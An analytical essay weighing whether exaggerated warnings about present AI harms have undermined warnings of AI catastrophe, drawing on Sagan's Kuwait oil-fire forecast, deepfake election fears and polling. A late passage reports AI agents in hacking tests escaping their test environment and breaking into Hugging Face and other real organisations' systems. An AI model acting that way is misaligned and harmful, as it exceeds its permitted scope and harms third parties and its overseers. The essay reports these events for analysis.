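Lopez and colleagues count the result for one voice as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed opinions of the others. But participants who heard a single assistant fail repeatedly at one job trusted it more at the rest, whereas the argument about lost credibility requires them to trust it less. Reliable rooms may have seemed better by contrast with the unreliable one. This is likelier than participants simply learning that those rooms worked, because people with four voices had the same chance to learn this and their trust stayed flat. Lopez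 and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jennifer Ross with a similar result. The number of voices made no clear difference to how often people used the assistants, so it may have affected their stated trust more than their behavior.

These students had 48 rounds of evidence on the rooms that worked, but a listener comparing two AI warnings has no similar evidence. A speaker who is wrong about deepfakes can't offset the error with a record of correct extinction forecasts.

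There is less evidence about human speakers. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, one surprising claim made a person's next claim less convincing, but both claims were about medicine, so the experiments did not test whether distrust spreads to a different subject. In *The Importance of Multiple Performance Criteria for Understanding Trust in Risk Managers*, Johnson and White (2010) studied the redevelopment of contaminated land and standards for drinking water. They argue that people can reasonably trust an official on one part of the job but not another, such as protecting health but not controlling costs, and offer preliminary evidence that researchers should measure trust in each part separately.

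The gauge experiments used machines, so they also can't show whether distrust spreads further when it is caused by dishonesty rather than incompetence. It probably should, because a man who misjudges elections may still be a good engineer, but if he inflated his election forecasts to get attention, he could do the same with any subject. This is the strongest reason to expect exaggeration to do more harm than honest error.

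### The Kuwait oil fires

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave both kinds of warning within a few years, based on one theory. In 1983 he, Richard Turco and three colleagues argued that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to chill the Earth for months, an effect now called nuclear winter. The scientists wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that Sagan took the warning to the popular media in October, two months before the paper appeared in the journal Science. Most people therefore heard it from him.

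While Iraq occupied Kuwait in the winter of 1990–91, its army seemed likely to burn the oil wells. King Hussein of Jordan warned that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) reports that Sagan disagreed in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January 1991, writing that the smoke could instead cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate nuclear winter. On the television programme Nightline, he compared the possible effects with those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which brought a year without a summer. Turco thought that a month of burning could darken up to a fifth of the world's skies.

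Iraqi soldiers then set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters took until November to cap the last one. The sky over the Gulf went dark and the region cooled, but little smoke rose high enough to spread around the world. The Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires* reports that specialists who met after six months to assess the damage found the climate "neither appreciably warmer nor perceptibly colder". The king and Sagan had both been wrong, and Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

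It is less clear whether Sagan exaggerated. He wrote that the smoke "could" cool the hemisphere, and those who turned out to be right also had incomplete evidence. Sagan had about two minutes in all on Nightline (Discover, 1992). Turco told the magazine that the conditions attached to a forecast drop out on television, "and you get saddled with one prediction".

Discover also suggested that many people might now wonder whether to listen when such forecasters warned of other disasters, such as global warming. That would be same-speaker spillover for Sagan and same-group spillover for every other climate modeller. But this was a journalist's guess about readers, and no pollster seems to have checked it.

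Critics of nuclear winter have cited the Kuwait oil fires ever since. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on Nightline, wrote for the Independent Institute that the smoke rained out after a few days and that nuclear winter was "politics disguised as science". American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) presents the fires as a real-world test of Sagan's model and complains that his television fame had given him an outsized reputation.

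The fires are some evidence against the theory, even for someone who fully trusts Sagan's honesty. Nuclear winter requires smoke to reach the stratosphere, above the rain, and stay there. Sagan thought the oil smoke would do so, but most of it didn't. Peter Hobbs, who studied the smoke from aircraft, said that some of the numbers behind nuclear winter were probably a little overblown. But the failed forecast does not refute the theory, because the heat of a burning city can drive smoke much higher than hundreds of separate wells can. Scientists who use newer climate models, including one of Sagan's original co-authors, still publish studies of nuclear winter.

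Sagan's failed warning about the Kuwait oil fires is a less useful precedent for AI than it first appears, because it shared a mechanism with his warning about nuclear winter. A claim that chatbots will close half the country's call centres has much less in common with a claim that a superintelligent system would resist control. If the first claim failed, that would be weaker evidence against the second, and any damage to the second claim's credibility would have to come mainly from distrust.

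### Global cooling and expired deadlines

Most of the people who lost credibility over global cooling had not made the claim. Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen slightly since the 1940s, and some scientists in the 1970s worried that dust and pollution would block more sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold rise in such particles might be enough to start an ice age. Schneider soon concluded that they had overestimated the cooling. In 1975 the Newsweek article "The Cooling World" warned of falling harvests.

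Most climatologists who published on the question expected warming. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck later reviewed the scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 and counted 7 that predicted cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that took neither side. People who now say that scientists used to predict an ice age are blaming a whole profession for a minority of its papers and some memorable journalism. Scott Alexander feared the same pattern for AI researchers and deepfakes.

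Opponents of climate policy make similar arguments with newer material. Svab (2023), in *Climate Scientists' Credibility Hurt*, claims that dozens of failed predictions by environmental experts now weaken the latest warnings. A list like this combines all three kinds of spillover, because it uses different people's forecasts about different dangers to discredit whoever is speaking today. Svab argues that credibility should have fallen but does not measure whether it did.

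In *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, the British campaign group Net Zero Watch makes the narrower complaint that researchers and journalists treated RCP8.5, a deliberately extreme high-emissions scenario, as the expected future. The group praises the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr for objecting, but by its own account he accepted that climate change was real and that emissions justified action. He rejected one overstated claim and still believed the rest, much as Lee and Moray's operators did with their pasteurisation plant.

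*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) is a more systematic study of 79 catastrophic climate forecasts made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. People can observe the outcome of a forecast that the world will end only if it fails, because no one would survive a correct one. Those who make such forecasts therefore can't build up a record of successes.

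Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists. This may explain how careful forecasters share the blame for other people's mistakes. A reader who searches for climate forecasts mostly finds confident ones, and if she attributes them all to "scientists", she will think scientists have a worse record than they do. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at "perhaps 10%" may likewise be judged by the predictions of people who name a year for it.

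Rode and Fischbeck suspect that climate scientists who want to appear unanimous make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility. That is plausible, but they studied forecasts and how visible those forecasts were. Their work shows that many forecasts have failed, but they did not compare people who knew about the 48 expired deadlines with people who didn't, so it does not show that these failures make anyone less likely to believe the next forecast.

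### New doubters and old opponents

If the Kuwait forecast made people stop believing in nuclear winter, some people should have believed in it in 1990, seen that the fires had much less effect than Sagan forecast, and changed their minds because they no longer trusted him. The critics who made the most use of the fires don't fit this pattern. Singer was already arguing with Sagan on television before anyone knew what the fires would do. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" in the 1980s, as quoted in WattsUpWithThat's *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Oil experts had rejected the fear of a nuclear winter from burning wells by mid-January 1991, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* reported.

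One critic's distrust spread in the opposite direction, from the catastrophic warning about nuclear war to the near-term warning about the Kuwaiti oil fires. *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires* (Johnston 1991), a letter that a Texas newspaper printed the day before Sagan's article appeared, called talk of a global nuclear winter more sensationalism than science. One of Johnston's reasons was that Sagan had already exaggerated how few warheads could cause one. A survey taken afterwards would have found that Johnston disbelieved both warnings, and a careless reader could have wrongly concluded that the oil-fire warning had made him doubt the nuclear one.

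The public cases mostly show a failed forecast giving existing opponents a better argument. But the Dallas Morning News and Discover were not campaigning against nuclear winter, and through them the failure reached readers who may have had no view. Some of those readers may have become doubters, but nobody recorded whether they did.

Of the three kinds of spillover, same-speaker spillover has the most direct evidence. Collins and colleagues measured it using statements made by people, though the effect was modest and the topics were closely related. Same-group spillover produced larger effects in the airline experiments, where one company was responsible for everything on the list. AI researchers at rival companies and universities have less in common than a pilot and a maintenance manager at the same airline, but a reader who knows them only as "AI experts" may not distinguish between them.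 There is little evidence of same-category spillover, although many people argue that listeners should distrust all predictions of disaster. American pupils came to fear marijuana much less between 2005 and 2017, while their fear of heroin rose.

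## Which warnings about present AI harms were exaggerated

Jones's example of a failed warning about AI was job losses, and Scott Alexander's example of an inflated one was deepfakes. Judging these and other warnings against the evidence at the time, and then against what happened, gives five possible verdicts:

- False when made: the facts at the time already contradicted it.
- Unsupported when made: nobody had adequate evidence for it.
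- Premature: something like the predicted harm came, but later than the warning implied.
- Not yet decidable: the deadline is still ahead, or nobody has measured the outcome well enough.
- Borne out: the harm came about as predicted, or was worse.

Warnings that were false or unsupported when made are exaggerated. A premature warning may also be exaggerated, depending on how confidently the speaker gave it. The warnings below attracted a lot of attention and are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all AI warnings were exaggerated.

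### Deepfakes and elections

In June 2019 Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, opened the hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* with a warning about the 2020 presidential election (Schiff, 2019). He imagined a foreign state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe, and troll farms flooding social media with machine-written news. He wanted social media companies to act before "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

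*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects about a dozen warnings about deepfakes from politicians, academics and security companies. Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States once required aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but now required only a realistic fake video. The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney wrote that well-timed fakes were bound to tip an election "sooner or later", a prediction that no single election can disprove. The security company Nisos was one of the few to forecast, a year before the vote, that deepfakes would not feature widely in disinformation.

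Nisos was right, and malicious political deepfakes played almost no part in the 2020 campaign. Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in faked images, told NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) that a deepfake was a bazooka and ordinary video editing a slingshot, and that "the slingshot works". Schiff's main example of a damaging video at his own hearing was also ordinary editing, a clip of Nancy Pelosi altered by hand that drew millions of views in two days.

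Meneses thinks that the warnings prevented the harm. Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against manipulated video, California and Texas passed laws, and the public became more alert. As with Y2K, this defence depends on what the precautions achieved, and here they look weak. The winning entry in Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes missed more than a third of them. Thousands of other deepfakes, mostly pornographic, circulated in the same period. Meneses also gives a reason unrelated to the warnings, that good deepfakes were still difficult to make and simpler lies worked.

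One part of Schiff's statement holds up better, his claim that people would be able to dismiss real recordings as fakes. According to Meneses, something like this had already happened in Gabon that January, when soldiers attempted a coup after mistaking a genuine video of their president for a forgery.

People repeated these warnings for 2024, when the technology was much better. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, a debate between Farid and McIsaac (2024), Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the election, although nobody knew how much. Such a vague claim is hard to prove wrong. Other predictions were bolder, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" quoted in *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections.

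In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. Some were parodies, and one candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

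American figures support the same conclusion. The News Literacy Project, which teaches people to check news, gathered more than 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election, and Mind Matters' *At Gizmodo* reports that AI had produced only 6% of them. The most notorious case was a phone message that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for a dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic.

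Counts like these miss fakes that nobody noticed, and they don't measure the effect of the fakes they include. Daniel Schiff, a researcher, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they had a prediction of their own to defend. But the original warnings were about swinging elections, and there was already good reason to doubt that video could easily do so. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. A shocking fake might have more effect than an advertisement, but those who expected this had little evidence for it.

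The predicted volume arrived in 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) renewed the warning a month before the US midterms. Two weeks before the vote, Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reported that the fear had become reality. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made ads by May, worth about $20 million. By September, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164, 69% of which carried no notice of AI use. In October the project put the total at 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

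The final estimate was at least $187 million. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), political strategists said the ads had not been decisive. One ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", and few viewers can have mistaken it for real footage. A Dallas voter remembered thinking the ads were obviously fake but couldn't recall what any of them said.

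The interviews and election results used as evidence don't fully support the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. A president's party usually does badly in midterms, so Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Ken Paxton, whose supporters used a fake video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, beat Cornyn in the Texas primary, but nobody knows whether the video helped.

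Warnings that AI-made video would fill election campaigns were therefore six years early if they referred to 2020, and two years early if they referred to 2024. Warnings that such video would soon decide national elections were unsupported at the time and still are.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was also premature, judging by Jack Clark's account of which misuses followed and when. The company released the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months, and the full model that November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

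It is harder to say that OpenAI exaggerated. It called its decision to hold back the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers described the model as "too dangerous to release", and most people who remember the episode remember that phrase. OpenAI could have foreseen the headlines, but it claimed that misuse was possible and that studying it justified a short delay.

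The same fear returned in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful language model. By late 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had found no evidence that anyone had used it or any other language model to persuade voters on a large scale.

### Help for novices making biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not get from search engines or textbooks. He said AI could already supply a little of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in the rest and enable many more people to carry out large attacks. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, but the claim that AI helps beginners in a laboratory is about the present, and researchers can test it.

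*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

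Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

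The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25, which is within that range. They were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI, but the trial could not rule out that they were right about how much AI would help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It is not yet possible to tell whether Amodei's warning was correct. The three years he gave ended in July 2026, but the trial covers only models from 2025. Hong and colleagues say their results may not reflect the worst case, because models and specialised biology tools have improved since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In June 2026 Anthropic said that one of its newer models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that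 the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Amodei's warning also rested partly on a study that Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence at the time supported it.

### Jobs

Predictions that AI will take people's jobs differ greatly in what they claim. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations that computers could take over in "perhaps a decade or two". They were estimating what machines might be able to do, but the press often reported the figure as a forecast of unemployment. That forecast would have looked poor after ten years, but the estimate of what was technically possible cannot be fully judged until 2033.

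In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The prediction counts as premature, since he may yet be right about the direction. It was also an exaggeration, because nothing known in 2016 made it obvious, and a medical student who took his advice would have made a serious mistake.

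In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. American unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025. The best evidence of an effect on beginners comes from payroll records covering millions of workers, studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the gap was 19%.

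This evidence fits both Amodei's warning about what AI would do by 2030 and a much milder outcome. The Stanford comparison cannot show that AI caused the whole gap, because higher interest rates and earlier overhiring hit software companies at about the same time as chatbots appeared, although young workers' losses remained in comparisons within the same firm. Jones was right that mass unemployment had not arrived, but he judged Amodei's warning too early, and it still cannot be settled.

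### Water

In 2024 the Washington Post, with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, reported that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water, a little more than a small bottle. Data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and many power stations also use water. At the time, AI companies published almost nothing about what one request consumed, so the researchers had to rely on assumptions.

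In August 2025 Google said that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Google's figure leaves out the power stations. American data centres' electricity takes about 4.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour to generate, so the missing part is roughly

0.24 × 4.5 ≈ 1.1 millilitres

This brings the total to about 1.3 millilitres, or one four-hundredth of the Post's figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google also said it had cut the energy for each request 33-fold in a year. Multiplying by 33 gives 43 millilitres, which is still only a twelfth of the bottle the Post reported. The true gap could be smaller, because a long email may take more computing than a typical request and Google took the measurements itself. The Post's claim was unsupported when it was printed, though companies that withheld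 the data deserve much of the blame.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of the surrounding municipality. Andy Masley, a blogger, noticed that the comparison rested on a mix-up between litres and cubic metres, which made it about a thousand times too large. Hao had relied on figures from a local authority, and she published a correction. Hers is the only claim in this section that was plainly false when made, and it was an honest mistake.

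Data centres can still strain a water supply, and neither error changes that. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water consumed in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. People who warned about particular dry towns had a good case, but the national comparisons with bottles did not strengthen it.

### Ransomware

Criminals use ransomware to lock an organisation's files, then demand money to unlock them. In April 2025 researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security, which sells protection against cyberattacks, published a working paper claiming that AI was behind about 80% of 2,800 recent ransomware attacks.

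The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper listed almost every major ransomware gang as a user of AI without giving evidence. Some of the gangs it listed had been inactive for years. MIT took the paper down in November 2025. It is safer to call the 80% figure unsupported than false, because nobody knows the real share.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The withdrawn paper was therefore no reason to dismiss AI-assisted extortion altogether.

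### Warnings that proved right or too mild

While politicians worried about elections, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, of which 96% were pornographic. Nearly all used women's faces without their consent. Alexander's review, published a few months later on Slate Star Codex, treated pornography as a trivial exception to an exaggerated panic, but by 2026 it was the main deepfake problem. That January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

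Citron had been warning about sexual deepfakes for as long as she had about election deepfakes. A reader who stopped listening to her because deepfakes caused little disruption in the 2020 election would have missed her warning about sexual deepfakes, which came true.

It is less clear whether warnings about AI persuasion were exaggerated. Sam Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. *Don't Panic Yet* was more skeptical, citing studies in which chatbots changed people's minds about conspiracy theories and vaccines but did no better than the best existing messages. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three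 times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money.

Pending checks by other researchers, this supports Altman's prediction about ability but does not yet support the fear for elections. Sceptics mainly argued that persuasion works only on people who are paying attention, and a voter who skips a Trojan horse video is unlikely to have a long political conversation with a machine. The 2026 ads were mostly conventional attack ads with cheaper images, so they tested very little of what AI persuasion can do.

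The intrusions of 2026 are the most serious case. In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and other researchers warned that autonomous AI systems might exploit security weaknesses while pursuing unintended goals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

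These agents were taking hacking tests, so it was no surprise that they tried to break into something, but nobody had intended them to attack the target they chose. The damage was also far below catastrophe. Still, many people in 2024 would have called the warning science fiction, and a limited version of it came true within about two years.

### Who gave the warnings

The table sorts the warnings and records whether the people who gave them also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.

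| Warning | Who gave it | Verdict | Do they also warn of AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chilean data centre could use a thousand times a municipality's water | Journalist (Hao) | False when made | No |
| One AI-written email uses a bottle of water | Academics and press | Unsupported when made | Not prominently |
| AI is behind 80% of ransomware attacks | Academics and a security company | Unsupported when made | Not prominently |
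| Deepfakes will soon decide national elections | Politicians, academics, press | Unsupported when made | Mostly not |
| AI-made video will fill election campaigns | Politicians, academics, press | Premature | Mostly not |
| People will misuse GPT-2 | AI company (OpenAI) | Premature | Yes |
| AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Academic (Hinton) | Premature, and overconfident | Yes |
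| AI will help many more people make biological weapons | AI company (Amodei) | Not yet decidable | Yes |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 | AI company (Amodei) | Not yet decidable | Yes |
| Deepfakes will become a tool of sexual abuse | Academics and campaigners | Borne out, and worse | Mostly not |
| AI will become superhuman at persuasion | AI company (Altman) | Largely borne out | Yes |
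| AI agents may break into systems unbidden | Academics (Bengio, Hinton, Russell) | Borne out on a small scale | Yes |

Most of the clear exaggerations came from people who are not known for warning about extinction. Some people who warn about present harms oppose extinction warnings. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination as the real dangers, and call the idea of machines destroying humanity a fantasy. If they turned out to have overstated wage theft, this could damage the credibility of Yoshua Bengio, who does warn about extinction, only among people who see him as part of the same group.

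The people who do warn of catastrophe have a better record in the table, partly because they word their forecasts in ways that are hard to prove wrong. Altman gave no date for superhuman persuasion, and Amodei's forecasts use "could" and allow several years. Their record might also have looked worse with a different choice of warnings.

Some of the people who warned about AI's effect on elections also warned about human extinction. Who Targets Me's *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* divides those who made the dire predictions for 2024 into political people who didn't understand the technology and technology people who didn't understand campaigns. The second group included Altman, who told the Senate in 2023 that AI's power to manipulate voters was among his greatest concerns, and who signed a statement on the risk of extinction two weeks later. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who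 campaign against harmful technology, said in a talk that spring that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that computing power would decide the ones after it. That prediction can't be tested until 2028. They began the same talk with a survey about AI causing human extinction.

Among AI researchers generally, the two worries often go together. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which 86% of researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. In the same survey, at least 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, whichever way the question was worded. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about 24% would hold both views (86 + 38 − 100). This figure is rough because different respondents answered different sets of questions. Most respondents have also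 probably never warned the public about either risk.

Hinton is the best single case for the argument. He overstated AI's near-term effect on radiologists in a prediction that anybody could check, and it failed publicly. He later became perhaps the most famous person warning that AI could wipe out humanity. If exaggerating AI's near-term effects discredits a speaker's warnings about extinction, people who know about the radiologist prediction should believe him less than people who don't.

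## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe have lost credibility

If failed warnings about deepfakes and jobs have discredited the warning about extinction, fewer people should fear extinction now than in 2023, when several famous scientists began to warn the public about it. Polls that repeat the same question over several years can roughly test this. A more direct test would be to ask people whether they remember Hinton's prediction about radiologists and then whether they believe him about extinction, but no pollster seems to have done so.

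### Fear of extinction since 2023

Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that data comparing attitudes to AI over time is rare because most surveys cover only one point in time. The most useful exception is polling by YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found 43%. The figure had fallen to 36% by the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026), one point below the April 2023 figure.

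The drop to 36% is what we would expect if the warnings had lost credibility. It is too large to be chance, since polls of this size have a margin of error of about four points. The timing also fits, because YouGov began interviewing three weeks after a presidential election that deepfakes had not disrupted, despite all the warnings that they would.

The recovery is harder to explain that way, because most of the lost concern had returned by June 2025, although the election warnings were still as wrong as before. Either people forgot about them, or something else outweighed them, or they had never caused the drop. YouGov's figures on jobs also count against spillover. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%. If disbelief in warnings about jobs had spread to warnings about extinction, fear of extinction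 should have been falling too, but it rose seven points in the last half-year of that period.

People who follow AI closely were the most likely to know that the election warnings had not come true. Yet in the December 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, well above the average. Age may explain some of the difference. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

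That second poll also suggests that many people hold these opinions loosely. YouGov found that 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, yet 46% were concerned about extinction from AI, which is only one of the possible causes. AI ranked fifth of the nine dangers listed, well behind nuclear weapons and world war. A change of a few points in answers like these may mean very little.

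Politics seems to affect concern about AI catastrophe more than anyone's forecasting record does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. A failed prediction about deepfakes gives both groups the same reason for doubt, so the gap more likely arose because a Republican president was promoting AI, which would make liberals warier of it and might reassure conservatives.

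### Worry about AI in general

Pew and Gallup have also repeated broader questions about AI that do not mention extinction. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the wording for each year. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good.

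| Americans who say | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | 45% |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

Gallup's figures dip and recover much as YouGov's do, which suggests that fear of extinction partly follows people's general mood about AI. That mood could improve because people find a chatbot useful, even if they never think about past warnings or who made them.

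Pew's overall figure for concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and has stayed there. ChatGPT and the first widely reported extinction warnings both arrived in those months, so either could explain the rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows more change among adults under 30, whose concern fell from 42% to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026.

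In all these series the pollsters interview different people each time or report only totals, so changes of mind in opposite directions can cancel out. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed the same 1,241 people from early spring to summer 2026. The share of the full sample who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, so people became much more hostile to one present nuisance without changing their view of AI as a whole. The last interviews were on 19 July, too early for most people to have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face.

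Several polls from September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, show widespread alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico survey in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked that result to recent warnings from the industry.

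These figures don't show that fear has surged since YouGov's 45% in the spring, because the questions differ. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 voters, taken shortly before the summer's incidents, in which only 27% called extinction from AI likely. Someone can be concerned about an event and see a moderate risk of it while still thinking it unlikely. Answers to a repeated Reuters/Ipsos question changed much less, with the share who thought AI was harming society rising from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

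### Why the trend cannot isolate the cause

Fear of extinction was about as common in the spring of 2026 as it had been three years earlier, but that doesn't prove that exaggeration did no damage. AI models became far more capable over those years, and seeing one write working software gives a person a new reason to take the danger seriously. If failed predictions had lowered concern by ten points and better models had raised it by nine, YouGov would have recorded a change from 46% to 45%, which it could also have recorded if neither had mattered. Later polls are even harder to interpret because the incidents of July 2026 gave people evidence about AI that didn't depend on trusting anybody's forecast.

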